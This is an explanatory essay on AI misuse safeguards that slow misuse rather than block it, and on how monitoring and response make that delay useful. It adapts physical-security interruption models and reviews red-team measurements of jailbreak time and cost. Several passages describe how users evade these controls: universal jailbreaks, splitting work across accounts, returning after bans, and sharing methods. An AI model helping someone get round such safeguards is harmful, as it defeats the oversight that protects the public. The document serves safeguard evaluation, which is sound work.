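# Assessing AI safeguards that slow misuse, together with the monitoring and response behind them

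## What friction-based safeguards are

Companies that offer AI models as online services use safeguards against misuse. They train the model to refuse dangerous requests, check who holds an account, limit how much an account can do and close the accounts of people who break the rules. Some of these measures aim to stop misuse completely, but in practice many only make it slower, more expensive or easier to notice, an effect commonly called friction. It is hard to judge how much protection friction gives, because a delay often helps only if somebody uses the extra time to respond.

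For example, a person with no training in a dangerous field might want a model's help with a harmful project that needs about sixty answers over five weeks (the numbers are illustrative). The company checks the person's identity before they can open an account. A daily usage limit spreads the questions out. The model refuses most of them at first, so the person spends evenings rewording them, and many of those evenings produce nothing. After repeated suspicious requests, the company temporarily suspends the account, then sends a warning, then closes the account permanently. Opening a new one requires another identity.

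*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer who uses all of these obstacles except the usage limit. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each claim, that a system's risk stays below a stated level. The adversary in this one is a "novice actor", someone with little or no experience in the relevant field and less than $30,000 to spend. A project counts as a misuse attempt only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it. The developer also runs classifiers, programs that sort text into harmful and harmless, on users' messages and the model's answers. The classifiers reject harmful material and log the incident. In the worst cases, a human reads the log and reports the user to the authorities.

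The person could still finish the project, but it might take eight weeks instead of five and leave a record of rejected requests under their own name. Whether the three extra weeks protect anyone depends on what the company does during that time.

A **friction-based safeguard** makes misuse slower, more expensive or more likely to be detected, or steers the user to a safer route, but doesn't reliably prevent misuse. A **blocking safeguard** aims to prevent a harmful request from succeeding. The same tool can be either, depending on whether the user can get around it, regardless of what the developer intended. For example, a refusal is a block for a user if nobody with their skills ever gets past it, but it adds only a day of friction if they can get around it in a day.

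A safeguard can also change from blocking misuse to only slowing it, even if nobody modifies it. A refusal that stops a novice may not stop an expert, and one that worked last month may fail once somebody publishes a way around it. The worst case is what Clymer and colleagues call a universal jailbreak, a method that turns any refused question into one that the model will answer as if it had no restrictions. The person in the example then has to search only once and can get the remaining answers with almost no effort. The developer that Clymer and colleagues describe therefore retrains the model and the classifiers every 24 hours on newly discovered weaknesses, so that the person has to start searching again.

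Developers and evaluators do not always make clear whether they are promising to block misuse or only to slow it. *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, includes a sample requirement that safeguards "must prevent" users from carrying out malicious cyberattacks with the model. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, by Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), has the more modest aim of making access to dangerous capabilities "difficult or unappealing" for bad actors. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* page for software developers is more modest still, and gives the purpose as supporting legitimate research "while slowing misuse". A promise to slow misuse is easier to keep, but it leaves open how much slowing is enough.

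### Cost, exposure and channelling

The AI Security Institute sorts safeguards by where they act. Access safeguards keep bad actors out of the system, system safeguards withhold harmful behaviour from someone already inside, and maintenance safeguards keep the other two working over time. This is a sensible way to list safeguards, but for judging friction it is more useful to sort them by their effect on the person who encounters them. There are roughly three kinds of effect.

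Some measures increase the **time or money** that misuse requires. Usage limits and repeated refusals take up time. Developers can also make jailbreaks more expensive. The hypothetical developer in Clymer and colleagues pays outsiders who report jailbreaks, and buys jailbreaks on black markets whenever the price falls below what a novice might spend, so that cheap ones don't stay useful for long. Shah and colleagues make a similar argument about removing dangerous knowledge from a model after training. They write that researchers have not yet achieved complete removal, but that if users can reach a model only through the company's own service, even a method that just makes the knowledge more expensive to restore would reduce risk.

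Other measures raise **exposure**, the chance that misuse has consequences for the person behind it. An identity check barely slows down someone who is willing to give a real name, but it attaches that name to everything they do afterwards. The practice comes from banking, where it is called "know your customer", or KYC. Shah and colleagues give an example from banking of how evasion itself can be made risky. US banks must report transactions above $10,000 in a day, so some customers began to split large sums into smaller ones, and legislators then made the splitting a crime. An AI company cannot create crimes, but it can treat attempts to get around its safeguards as grounds for closing an account, and some companies do ban users who break their policies.

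The remaining measures **channel** use by letting a request through in a safer form or sending the user somewhere else. Shah and colleagues distinguish "hard" interventions, such as blocking an answer or replacing it with a stock reply, from "soft interventions". A soft intervention might add an instruction that guides the model towards a safer answer, or have a second model rewrite the answer without the harmful part. Tiered access also channels use. The company either reserves the most capable version for people it has vetted and gives everyone else a weaker one, or makes the capable version widely available and requires permission only when a request touches a dangerous capability.

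In February 2026, OpenAI used one form of channelling with GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability under its own risk policy. Automated monitors looked for suspicious activity and sent high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, an older and less capable model. Shah and colleagues had discussed this kind of switch a year earlier. They noted that it lets a developer keep watching a malicious user who is still using the system, but they attached two conditions: the weaker model must be incapable of large-scale harm, and the malicious user must not react to the change. OpenAI may not have met the second condition, because it showed users which model had answered so that people flagged by mistake could complain, and misusers could see this too.

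Most real measures do more than one of these things. Getting around a refusal takes time, and if the company logs it, each further attempt adds to the record. A ban takes away the person's account and, where identity checks are strict, makes it risky to open another. Separating the effects still matters, because added time and effort deter an impatient person even if nobody at the company is paying attention, whereas the risk of exposure does very little unless the person believes someone is watching.

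### What legitimate users pay

Friction affects not only the person in the example but also the much larger number of people using the service who have ordinary reasons to ask similar questions. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (2023) calls this the "Misuse-Use Tradeoff" and treats it as unavoidable. The paper still defends restrictions on what models can do, arguing that the case for them gets stronger as the potential harm increases and as the restrictions become more precise.

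Cybersecurity shows how hard it is to target these safeguards precisely. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a request to find vulnerabilities in "my code", which could come from a programmer who plans to fix them or an intruder who plans to exploit them. OpenAI admits that such restrictions have "created friction for good-faith work". Its remedy was a programme that let users keep the advanced capabilities if they verified their identity. Users whose accounts the monitors had rerouted to a less capable model could regain GPT-5.3-Codex by joining. OpenAI expected the rerouting to affect only "a very small portion of traffic", but gave no figure, and it conceded that joining would not suit everyone. It planned to switch in most cases from judging whole accounts to judging single requests.

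The demands on vetted users have grown since. FIDO Alliance's *OpenAI will gate its most capable cyber models*, from the industry association behind the passkey login standard, reports that from 1 September individual members had to protect their accounts with a hardware-backed passkey or fall back to default access. The rule exists because approved accounts are worth stealing, but researchers doing authorised defensive work now need a physical device. According to OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber common issues and troubleshooting*, a help page for the programme (now called Daybreak), approved individuals should check their plan, security keys and identity verification status before contacting support.

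Friction can burden honest users more than misusers. An honest security researcher meets the obstacle every time their work touches a sensitive subject, while a misuser who has found a way around it faces no further delay until someone fixes the weakness. Doubling the friction therefore does not necessarily double the protection, and may only make the system more inconvenient for honest users.

### The layers behind the friction

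A well-designed service has two further layers behind the obstacles that a user meets. The **monitoring layer** consists of the classifiers, account reviews and investigations that detect probable misuse during or after use. The **response layer** consists of the actions the company then takes, such as suspending the account, repairing the weakness, reporting the user to the authorities or withdrawing access. Shah and colleagues treat the two as one, defining monitoring to include responding in time to prevent severe harm. They are better treated separately, because a company can have excellent detection and nobody on duty to read the alerts.

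Developers measure how much friction a safeguard produces by engaging a **red team**, a group of people who try to get past it. In the procedure of Clymer and colleagues, experts write a set of harmful requests, the red team tries to get them fulfilled, and the developer records how many each member has had fulfilled after a given amount of time. The result is an **evasion cost**, the time or money a person must spend getting past safeguards to have a given number of harmful requests fulfilled.

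The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review with over 100 expert contributors, points out that a red team's failure to find a problem does not show that the risk is low. Results can depend on who is on the team, what instructions they receive and how many rounds they play. Real attackers may also try much harder than paid testers. Shah and colleagues would compensate by giving testers advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards or a version with looser settings.

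The strategy of combining imperfect measures is called **defence in depth**. Bengio and colleagues describe it as several independent, overlapping layers, so that if one fails the others still work, and they compare it to using vaccines, masks and hand-washing against infection. They illustrate it with a "Swiss cheese" diagram, in which each safeguard is a slice with holes and harm gets through only where the holes in all the slices line up.

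The picture is helpful, but much depends on whether the slices are independent, because slices with holes in the same places add little to one another. Shah and colleagues expect different detection methods to have "somewhat decorrelated failure modes", and note that the research they cite on combining methods has not quantified the benefit. The diagram also leaves out time. A slice either stops something or lets it through, while a friction-based safeguard delays it. Against a patient misuser, the value of that delay depends on what the safeguards behind it can do before the misuser finishes.

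### How well current safeguards work

Bengio and colleagues describe the technical safeguards of early 2026 as useful but imperfect. Developers still could not fully prevent their systems from carrying out well-known and overtly harmful requests. Attackers succeeded less often than before, but still at a relatively high rate. Monitoring user behaviour helped companies cut off malicious users, but some misuse was hard to detect, and enforcement sometimes hindered useful safety research. Bengio and colleagues also found little evidence on how well safeguards work across the many real-world uses of these systems, partly because developers vary widely in how much they disclose.

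Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in the second update to the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, found that sophisticated attackers could get past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. The figure is based on developers' own reports of prompt injection, the use of inputs designed to circumvent a model's safeguards, for major models released up to July 2025, so newer models may do better. It doesn't account for how long the attempts take or for any penalty for failing. A misuser might never get ten attempts on a service that closes accounts after a few suspicious requests, but could make them all in one evening on a service that reviews nothing.

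A figure in hours has the same gap. Suppose a red team reports that a service's safeguards take ten hours to get past. That figure is informative on its own about people who would give up sooner, and about anyone whom the model's help would save less than ten hours. Clymer and colleagues accept that experts can judge these clear-cut cases without a formal model. But the person with the five-week project will probably spend the ten hours. If nobody reads the flags, the project finishes slightly late. If a reviewer closes the account three hours after the first valid flag, and the identity check prevents a fresh start, the same ten-hour delay may have been enough to end the project. Shah and colleagues, writing from the developer's side, acknowledge that red teaming can measure how hard it is to reach a dangerous capability, but that relating this difficulty to overall risk needs more research.

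## How delay, detection and response depend on one another

Locks, fences and safes all give way eventually, so people who protect buildings have long had to estimate when each will fail and whether anyone will arrive first. Writers on computer security took up the same problem in the 1990s. Their answer applies fairly well to AI services, although it doesn't fit some features of digital misuse.

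### Protection in minutes

Burglary-resistant safes carry a rating in minutes. According to the retailer Safe & Vault Store, a safe rated TL-15 must withstand an attack with tools for 15 minutes of net working time, and one rated TL-30 for 30 minutes. The owner still has to make sure that somebody comes within that time. The rating applies only to the surfaces that the testers attacked. Under the standard from the safety organisation UL (2009), they attack the door and front face of a TL-15 safe, and a separate class, TL-15X6, covers the door and body.

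Winn Schwartau (1998), in *Time-based security explained*, applied this way of thinking to computers. In a later magazine article, Schwartau gives the rule as:

P > D + R

P is how long a protective measure holds, D is how long the defender takes to detect the attack, and R is how long the defender then takes to react. If P is greater than D + R, the defender stops the attack before it succeeds.

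Schwartau's main example is a jewellery shop. The window breaks at one blow of a hammer, so P is zero. The alarm goes off within a second, and the robbers assume that the police will need two minutes to arrive. This gives an exposure time, E = D + R, of 121 seconds, and the owner can ask how much jewellery a gang could carry off in that time. For a computer network, Schwartau supposes ten seconds to detect an intruder, two minutes to notify someone, five minutes for that person to get to where they can act and two minutes to fix the problem, a total of 9 minutes and 10 seconds. He adds that notification alone sometimes takes as long as 64 hours.

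Schwartau sets protection time (P) to zero for networks because he thinks nobody can measure how long their defences will hold. In a 2000 article for *Times Higher Education*, he argued that faster detection and reaction let defenders rely less on protection they can't measure. Assuming zero protection time is too pessimistic for AI services, where a red team can at least roughly estimate the effort needed to evade safeguards, but it is still a useful test. If somebody published a way around a model's refusals, those refusals would do almost nothing to slow misuse the next day, and the company would want to know how much a user could get from the model before it closed the account.

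The rule is itself incomplete because it treats D as a fixed number. Real monitors sometimes detect an attack late or miss it altogether, and if they miss it, no amount of protection time satisfies the inequality. Engineers at Sandia, an American national laboratory that works on nuclear security, had already dealt with this by calculating probabilities instead.

### Alarms that come too late

*Nuclear Power Plant Security Assessment Technical Manual* (Whitehead, Potter and O'Connor, 2007) divides the work of a protection system into detection, delay and response. Delay before detection "is of no value" to the system's effectiveness, because guards who don't know about an intruder can't use the extra time. Under the manual's definition, detection is complete only when a person has looked at the sensor's alarm and judged it to be valid.

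The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) also states in its guidance for nuclear sites that only delay after the first detection helps the response. The IAEA's 2025 *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems at Nuclear Facilities* includes one sample test plan for the delay a fence provides and another for response time, so an evaluator measures the two separately.

Whitehead and colleagues prefer to score a system by timely detection, the probability of detecting an intruder while the guards still have time to interrupt. They reject comparing the total delay along the intruder's route with the time guards need to arrive, because this ignores whether anyone has called the guards. They also reject adding up the chances of detection along the whole route, because this counts alarms that sound when the intruder has almost finished.

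Timely detection depends on what Whitehead and colleagues call the **critical detection point**, the last point on the intruder's route at which the remaining delay is still longer than the guards' response time. An alarm before that point can save the target, but a later one usually comes too late. They therefore assume that a clever intruder moves stealthily up to that point and then hurries.

Bennett's *EASI* (1977), short for Estimate of Adversary Sequence Interruption, turned this reasoning into a calculation simple enough for a pocket calculator. The appendix *EASI Model* in Mary Lynn Garcia's textbook *Design and Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems* defines the result as the probability that guards receive notice while they still have enough time to respond.

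The calculation begins with the sensors on the intruder's route. For each one, the analyst multiplies the chance that the sensor detects the intruder by the chance that the message reaches the guards. This gives the probability of an alarm, P(A). The analyst then adds up the expected time of every task that the intruder still has to complete after passing the sensor and subtracts the expected response time. Both times are uncertain, so EASI treats them as normally distributed and works out the probability that the guards arrive first, P(R|A). For a single sensor, the probability of interruption is:

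P(I) = P(A) × P(R|A)

If there are several sensors, the analyst adds up their contributions, counting each later sensor only when all the earlier ones failed to raise an alarm.

Bennett and Sasser (1978), in *EASI Program Improvements for HP-67 and TI-59 Calculators*, consider a saboteur who has to get past a fence, cross open ground and go through two locked doors. The probability of interruption is just 0.35, even though the whole route takes an expected 10.6 minutes and the guards need only four. A camera on the open ground has a 30% chance of detecting the saboteur. The sensors on the doors have a 97% chance each, but when the outer one goes off the saboteur needs only another 3.6 minutes, which is less time than the guards need, and when the inner one goes off, only six seconds.

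Raising the camera's detection rate from 30% to 80% lifts the probability of interruption to 0.75. Cutting the response time from four minutes to two lifts it to 0.91, because the sensor on the outer door then gives enough warning. If the inner door holds for one minute longer, the probability is about 0.87. But an extra hour at the fence would leave it at 0.35, because the saboteur would spend that hour before reaching the first sensor.

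*Path Analysis*, a Sandia training exercise from 2011, tests a series of improvements to a site's defenses against another saboteur. When the guards take 146 seconds to respond, their probability of interrupting the saboteur is 0.54. Cutting the response time to 90 seconds raises this to 0.88, and adding two minutes of delay at the target raises it to 0.99. The trainees then add a vibration sensor to the inner fence, and the probability stays at 0.99. The sensor might have been worth buying at the start, but after the other improvements it adds almost nothing to the probability of interruption.

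EASI examines one route at a time, and *Path Analysis* points out that the chosen route may not be the most vulnerable one. Whitehead and colleagues warn against fitting a costly vault door in a wall that hand tools could break through in seconds. Similarly, an AI company gains little by delaying misuse of its newest model by ten hours if an older model on the same service gives equally dangerous help after ten minutes and nobody reviews its logs.

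### The calculation for an AI service

The same reasoning works in days. All the numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose that a harmful project requires T days of using an AI service, that the monitoring layer notices it with probability q on each day, and that the company then needs R days to interrupt it. Noticing the project in its last R days comes too late, which leaves T − R useful days. The monitors miss the project on all of those days with probability (1 − q)^(T − R), so the chance of stopping it is:

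1 − (1 − q)^(T − R)

If R is at least as large as T, the chance is zero.

Suppose monitors have a 10% chance each day of noticing a project, and the company needs four days to respond. If the project takes five days, the monitors have only one day to notice it in time, so the company stops it with probability 0.10. If friction stretches the project to 20 days, they have 16 days, and the probability rises to about 0.81. The critical detection point moves from the end of day 1 to the end of day 16.

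The friction in every row of this table is the same, 15 extra days:

| Daily chance of noticing (q) | Days to respond (R) | Chance of stopping a 5-day project | Chance of stopping a 20-day project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 4 | 0.10 | 0.81 |
| 0.10 | 1 | 0.34 | 0.86 |
| 0.01 | 4 | 0.01 | 0.15 |
| 0.10 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

The 15 days add nothing if the company does no monitoring, or if it monitors well but takes 20 days to act. They add less with a one-day response than with a four-day response, because a company that responds in one day already had a fair chance of stopping the short project. Each useful day also adds less than the one before. With q at 0.10, the first useful day adds ten percentage points to the chance of stopping the project and the sixteenth adds about two.

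Delay before the first flag has value only if someone is monitoring the user during that time. This seems to conflict with the Sandia rule, because most of the 15 extra days may pass before anyone notices anything, and Whitehead and colleagues would give such delay no credit. The difference is in the sensors. A sensor on a door gets one chance, when the door opens, and an intruder who waits outside for an hour does not set it off. A monitor that reviews an account every day gets a new chance each day. But if a company takes two weeks to check someone's identity before it opens their account, the project finishes two weeks later and the monitors gain no useful days.

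The formula also assumes that a longer project gives the monitors more to notice, which is true of only some kinds of friction. Repeated refusals usually have this effect, since each reworded request adds to the record. A daily usage limit may not, because it can simply spread the same requests over more days. Suppose the project needs 60 requests and the monitors judge each one separately, with a 1% chance of noticing it. If the user sends them over five days, 12 arrive early enough for a four-day response, and the chance of stopping the project is about 0.11. Over 20 days, 48 arrive early enough and the chance is 0.38. Delaying the project further can't raise the chance above 0.45, because there are only 60 requests to notice, whereas under the daily formula it would keep rising towards 1.

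An evaluator therefore needs to know whether the monitors assess individual requests or accounts over time before crediting a usage limit with extra protection. The monitors' accuracy is a separate question, which q simplifies considerably.

### People who give up

The calculation so far covers only people who carry on to the end. It leaves out impatient people, whom friction can deter even without monitoring.

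Specialists in physical security know about this effect but mostly leave it out of their calculations. The IAEA describes deterrence as a decision not to attack because success looks too unlikely or the personal risk too high. Whitehead and colleagues accept that delay can contribute to deterrence, but they consider it impossible, or at least extremely difficult, to measure and don't discuss it further. Garcia is more dismissive, saying in an interview with Purvis (2013), *Here's How Real Security Systems Should Be Designed*, that an organisation should not count on deterring attackers because some are highly motivated or are not making logical decisions.

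That is a reasonable position for a nuclear power station, which has to plan for a determined and capable attacker even if one never comes. The people who misuse a public AI service are much more varied, and some are only briefly curious or angry. Deterrence could account for much of what friction achieves there, and leaving it out would undervalue the safeguard.

It helps to give the two benefits separate names. The **deterrence value** of friction is the share of would-be misusers who give up because of the added time, cost or trouble. Its **time-buying value** is the increase in the chance of stopping those who continue. If a share g gives up and the company stops the rest with probability s, the share of projects that fail is:

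g + (1 − g) × s

Suppose, again for illustration, that stretching the project from 5 days to 20 makes 40% of people give up. With no monitoring, 40% of projects fail. With a 10% daily chance of noticing and a four-day response, s is 0.81 and about 89% fail. Without the friction, the same monitoring and response would stop 10%.

A company that reports only the 89% hides how much that figure depends on the monitoring. If the monitoring breaks down, the figure falls to 40%. If somebody publishes an easy way around the friction, it may fall back to 10%, because people no longer have a reason to give up and the project takes five days again.

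The 40% is the least reliable number in the example because it depends on how much time and money misusers are willing to spend, which a risk estimate has to model explicitly. The two benefits also interact. Friction removes the least patient misusers first, and those who remain may be more careful than average. A company that measures q across all its suspicious accounts could then overestimate its chance of noticing the misusers who remain.

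A lack of detected misuse also doesn't prove that friction is deterring anyone. Whitehead and colleagues and the IAEA both warn against assuming that a system has deterred attackers because none has challenged it. If an AI company sees fewer flagged requests after adding an identity check, the check may have discouraged misusers, taught them to word their requests more carefully, or sent them to a competitor. Garcia criticizes deterrence partly because of this last possibility. If attackers go "down the street" to another target, she says, those at the first site are happy but society is no safer.

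### Where the comparison with buildings fails

A user who loses access to one AI model may be able to continue the same project on another company's model within minutes, while a burglar who gives up on one shop has to find another with something worth stealing. The formula gives the probability that one company interrupts the part of the project that uses its model. This equals the project's probability of failure only if the user has nowhere else to go.

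Even on a single service, interrupting a user doesn't always stop them. Sandia's method distinguishes interrupting an intruder from neutralising one, and *Path Analysis* multiplies the two probabilities to get the whole system's effectiveness. For an AI service, closing an account is the interruption, and whether it neutralises the user depends on how hard it is to come back. Suppose the company closes an account on day 14 of the 20-day project, and the person opens a new one that the company doesn't connect with the old. They still have the answers they collected and need only six more days. Because the response takes four days, the monitors must detect the new account within two days, and the chance of stopping the project this time is 0.19.

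An intruder also has to complete the tasks on a physical route in order, which is why EASI can add up their times. Requests to an AI model don't always depend on one another, so someone who divides the work among four accounts might finish in 5 days what a usage limit was supposed to spread over 20. Each account then has only a 0.10 chance of being closed in time, and closing one leaves the other three running unless the company can link them. Delay on a single account is therefore a poor measure of delay to a project. Linking the accounts, which identity checks can do, may matter more than limiting their usage.

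The first person to get around a model's refusals can also share the method, whereas a burglar who spends 30 minutes cutting open a safe saves the next burglar no time, apart from whatever they might learn from it. If the method is shared, a red team's estimate of the effort needed to evade the refusals may be accurate for the first person but too high for everyone afterwards, until the company fixes the weakness.

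Some of the differences favour the defender. Every request to a hosted model passes through the company's own computers, so the company can inspect all of them, whereas a camera on a fence covers only what is in front of it. The company can also suspend an account remotely, which removes the five minutes of travel from Schwartau's example. The remaining response time is mostly spent deciding whether a flag is valid, so a company that decides quickly could respond faster than any guard force.

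The hardest difference to make up for is that nobody can take information back. Whitehead and colleagues note that a thief at a nuclear site has to get out with the material, while a saboteur may need only to get in. The way out gives the guards more time. *Path Analysis* works through a theft in which the thief breaks into a vault, takes nuclear fuel and needs 140 seconds to leave the site. The critical detection point comes as the thief crosses the vault, with 260 seconds to go. Without the journey out, only 120 seconds would remain, and an alarm at that point would be too late because the guards need 146 seconds to respond. A harmful answer from an AI model involves no journey out, because the user has the information as soon as it appears on the screen.

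The user also gains something from an unfinished project. If the company notices the 20-day project on day 5 and closes the account on day 9, the formula counts this as a success, but at three answers a day the user already has 27 of the 60. Depending on the project, those 27 may be useless or may include the only ones that mattered. Schwartau's exposure time suits this situation better than a single probability because it draws attention to how much a user can obtain before the company acts. He cautions that his method must be applied separately to confidentiality, integrity and availability, the three things computer security protects, because each is breached in different ways and over different periods. A company can't undo the release of an answer the way it can restore a service that has gone down.

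Harm often requires more than answers, though. After the last conversation with the model, a person may still have to buy materials, build something or find a victim, which gives others time to intervene. An account ban no longer helps at that stage, but a report to the authorities can. The value of T in the formula therefore depends on the response the company has in mind. For a ban, T runs until the user has the last answer they need, while for a report to the police it runs until they are able to cause the harm, which might be months later.

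## Measuring how much a safeguard slows misuse

The 15 extra days in the example above were an assumption. A developer can instead measure the delay by having a red team attack the safeguards.

### Setting up the test

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) recommends evaluating safeguards in five steps, which AISI's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* sets out in full. The developer:

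1. states what the safeguards must achieve, against which misusers and under which assumptions;
2. lists the safeguards it plans to use;
3. gathers evidence that they are sufficient;
4. plans regular reassessments;
5. decides whether the evidence and the plan justify the claim it made in step 1.

The evidence can include red-teaming, automated attacks and tests on existing sets of harmful requests. AISI wants outsiders to gather some of it, or at least to check it.

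For a safeguard meant to slow misuse, the requirement in step 1 has to state how much it must slow misuse, so that the red team has something to measure. For example, it could require that a novice need at least 100 hours to get 60 harmful answers.

In Clymer and colleagues' procedure, the experts' requests cover every stage of a harmful project, in roughly the proportions a real misuser would need. If a request is too dangerous to show to testers, the developer can replace it with a safer one, but must then show that it trained the safeguards to refuse the substitute just as thoroughly. The people who build the safeguards never see the requests, so they can't tune the safeguards to the test.

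Some of the red team are contractors with a record of evading safeguards, and the rest are members of the public who join a bug bounty, a programme that pays for reported weaknesses. Contractors receive a flat wage and a bonus that grows with the risk they demonstrate, while bounty participants are paid only for requests they get the AI to fulfil. Nobody on the team should own shares in the developer, since a shareholder might prefer the safeguards to pass. The developer also drops contractors who do much worse than the others, in case they have become bored and stopped trying.

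Testers get at least the resources a novice would have, including the internet, other AI models, a cash budget and any public description of the safeguards. They can also attempt the requests in any order and start with the easiest, whereas a real misuser needs particular answers at particular stages. Clymer and colleagues give testers these advantages so that the test underestimates how hard the safeguards are to evade, because an overestimate could lead the developer to release a dangerous model.

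A tester submits whatever parts of the model's output seem to answer the request and receives a score. A score of 0 means the answer doesn't help, and 1 means it is as helpful as the same model's answer without safeguards. Safeguards also get some credit for channelling on this scale, because an answer that the system has made safer and less useful should score below 1.

Clymer and colleagues prefer to let testers resubmit answers without penalty, up to once every five minutes. Anthropic used the same approach in a bug bounty. Resubmitting without penalty makes the task easier than real misuse, where nobody marks the answers and a wrong one could waste weeks of work. Clymer and colleagues considered imitating real misuse more closely by penalising wrong submissions heavily, but that works only if testers don't already know the answers, and they may learn them over repeated rounds.

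An **evasion-cost curve** plots the number of requests a tester gets fulfilled against the hours the tester spends evading safeguards. Clymer and colleagues write E(r) for the time needed to get r requests fulfilled. They treat it as a random variable because some people are much faster than others, and they add a separate estimate of the time that would be lost to account bans.

The developer then combines the curves and extends them beyond the length of the test. This extrapolation is a weak point in the procedure, because 200 hours of testing provide little evidence about the next 200. Clymer and colleagues therefore recommend continuous testing.

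### Published times and prices

Published results tend to be single numbers rather than curves, and most give the time or money needed to find one universal jailbreak. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, compares two models released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to get past the first model's safeguards against biological misuse and over seven hours to get past the second's. AISI attributes such progress to additional layers of safeguards, such as Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, and to faster repair of known weaknesses. It still found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested. It expects a novice would take far longer than seven hours to develop a similar attack, but gives no estimate.

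The seven-hour figure comes from one of the most heavily defended categories of misuse. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a member of AISI's testing team, describes a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but only about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. The latest models from different companies took from 30 minutes to five hours. Davies calls time a "pretty rough metric" and says the team is working on better ones.

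More recent results for cyber misuse are similar. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI took six hours to develop a jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request in its test of GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model from spring 2026. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from verifying the final version. The six hours may understate the released model's protection. According to the security company Penligent, which cites OpenAI's documentation, AISI also found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before the next model, GPT-5.6, launched, some of them within hours. OpenAI fixed the ones AISI reported, but AISI expected further testing to uncover similar methods.

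The research non-profit FAR.AI measures the cost in dollars. In *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), Timm, Struppek and colleagues tested four models in July 2026 with 1,000 random and 500 expert-guided combinations of known jailbreak techniques. The requests covered five domains of threat: chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear, explosive, and cyber. The researchers called a jailbreak universal if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one domain.

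| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert-guided combinations | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

The $14,000 is a statistical lower bound because there were no successes to average. By a common rule of thumb, zero successes in 1,000 random trials is consistent with a true success rate of up to about three in a thousand. Timm and colleagues count more than 100 million possible combinations, so as many as 300,000 of them could still work.

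The result for GPT-5.6 Sol looks surprising after AISI's success with GPT-5.6 before launch. OpenAI's repairs may explain part of the difference, but the two teams also tested differently. AISI looks for new attacks, while Timm and colleagues excluded any method that adapts to the target model's responses. The $14,000 figure therefore applies to somebody who follows FAR.AI's procedure, and an expert with a new idea might spend much less. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which announced the results, also cautions that the figures assume an attacker who uses FAR.AI's tools and aren't market prices.

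OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a much larger effort but doesn't report how much work it takes to evade the safeguards. To counter biological and chemical misuse, OpenAI says it relies on refusals, blocks and bans to create "meaningful friction" for ordinary users. One part of its automated red-teaming used an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip), with access to the model's private reasoning and the internal safeguard policies. The search found new jailbreaks, which OpenAI then addressed, but the system card doesn't report their number, so readers can't calculate the average GPU-hours needed to find one.

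Four outside organisations also tested Astra and could see which stage of the safeguards had blocked an attempt. They found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which considered how much prohibited behaviour a jailbreak unlocked and how much it damaged the model's abilities. This is encouraging, but OpenAI doesn't report how many hours the testers spent, and a failed search of 20 hours would be much weaker evidence than one of 2,000.

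### Refusal rates

Developers more often publish the share of adversarial requests that a model refuses. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, a user would need about 12 attempts on average to get past Astra once, and two or three to get past Sol.

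Real attempts aren't independent, because a user who finds a method that works will use it again. The same 91.5% could describe a model whose safeguards fail at random on about one attempt in 12, or a model whose safeguards always fail against the same few methods. The second model would be much easier to misuse once people knew those methods.

Another test in the Astra system card comes closer to an evasion-cost curve. Automated attackers get n attempts and adjust their approach based on the model's answers, and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any attempt. Astra did better than earlier models. OpenAI ran this test on the model alone, without the classifiers that protect it in use, so real users should face more resistance than the automated attackers did. The test also counts attempts rather than hours, and an attempt might take a person anywhere from a minute to an evening.

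A developer can raise any of these figures by making the model refuse more of everything, so they are more useful alongside a measure of how often the model still answers harmless requests. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, found that Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of harmless requests answered fell from 99% to 95.3%.

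### Finding a method and using it

The time to a first success can give the wrong impression of how long a whole project would take. A misuser pays a **fixed cost** to find a method that works and a **marginal cost** for each request after that. If F is the fixed cost and m is the marginal cost, a simple version of the curve is:

E(r) = F + m × r

In this illustrative comparison, a project needs 60 answers from one of two services:

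| | Service A | Service B |
|---|---|---|
| Time to find a method (F) | 10 hours | 1 hour |
| Time per request afterwards (m) | 5 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Total for 60 requests | 15 hours | 31 hours |
| Total if somebody else shares the method | 5 hours | 30 hours |

Service B delays the whole project about twice as much as service A does, and it stays nearly as effective when people share what they find. An evaluator who reported only the time needed to find a method would rank service A as ten times stronger.

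The published times and prices for universal jailbreaks mostly estimate F. By definition, a universal jailbreak makes m very small, although some marginal cost can remain under the 75% threshold that Timm and colleagues use. A jailbreak that barely qualifies still fails on almost a quarter of the requests, and a misuser who needs those answers has to do more work to get them.

Part of the fortyfold difference between AISI's two results reflects whether a known method still worked. The 10-minute attack used a weakness that was already public, so it shows how quickly an expert could find and reuse an existing method, while the seven-hour attack required a new one.

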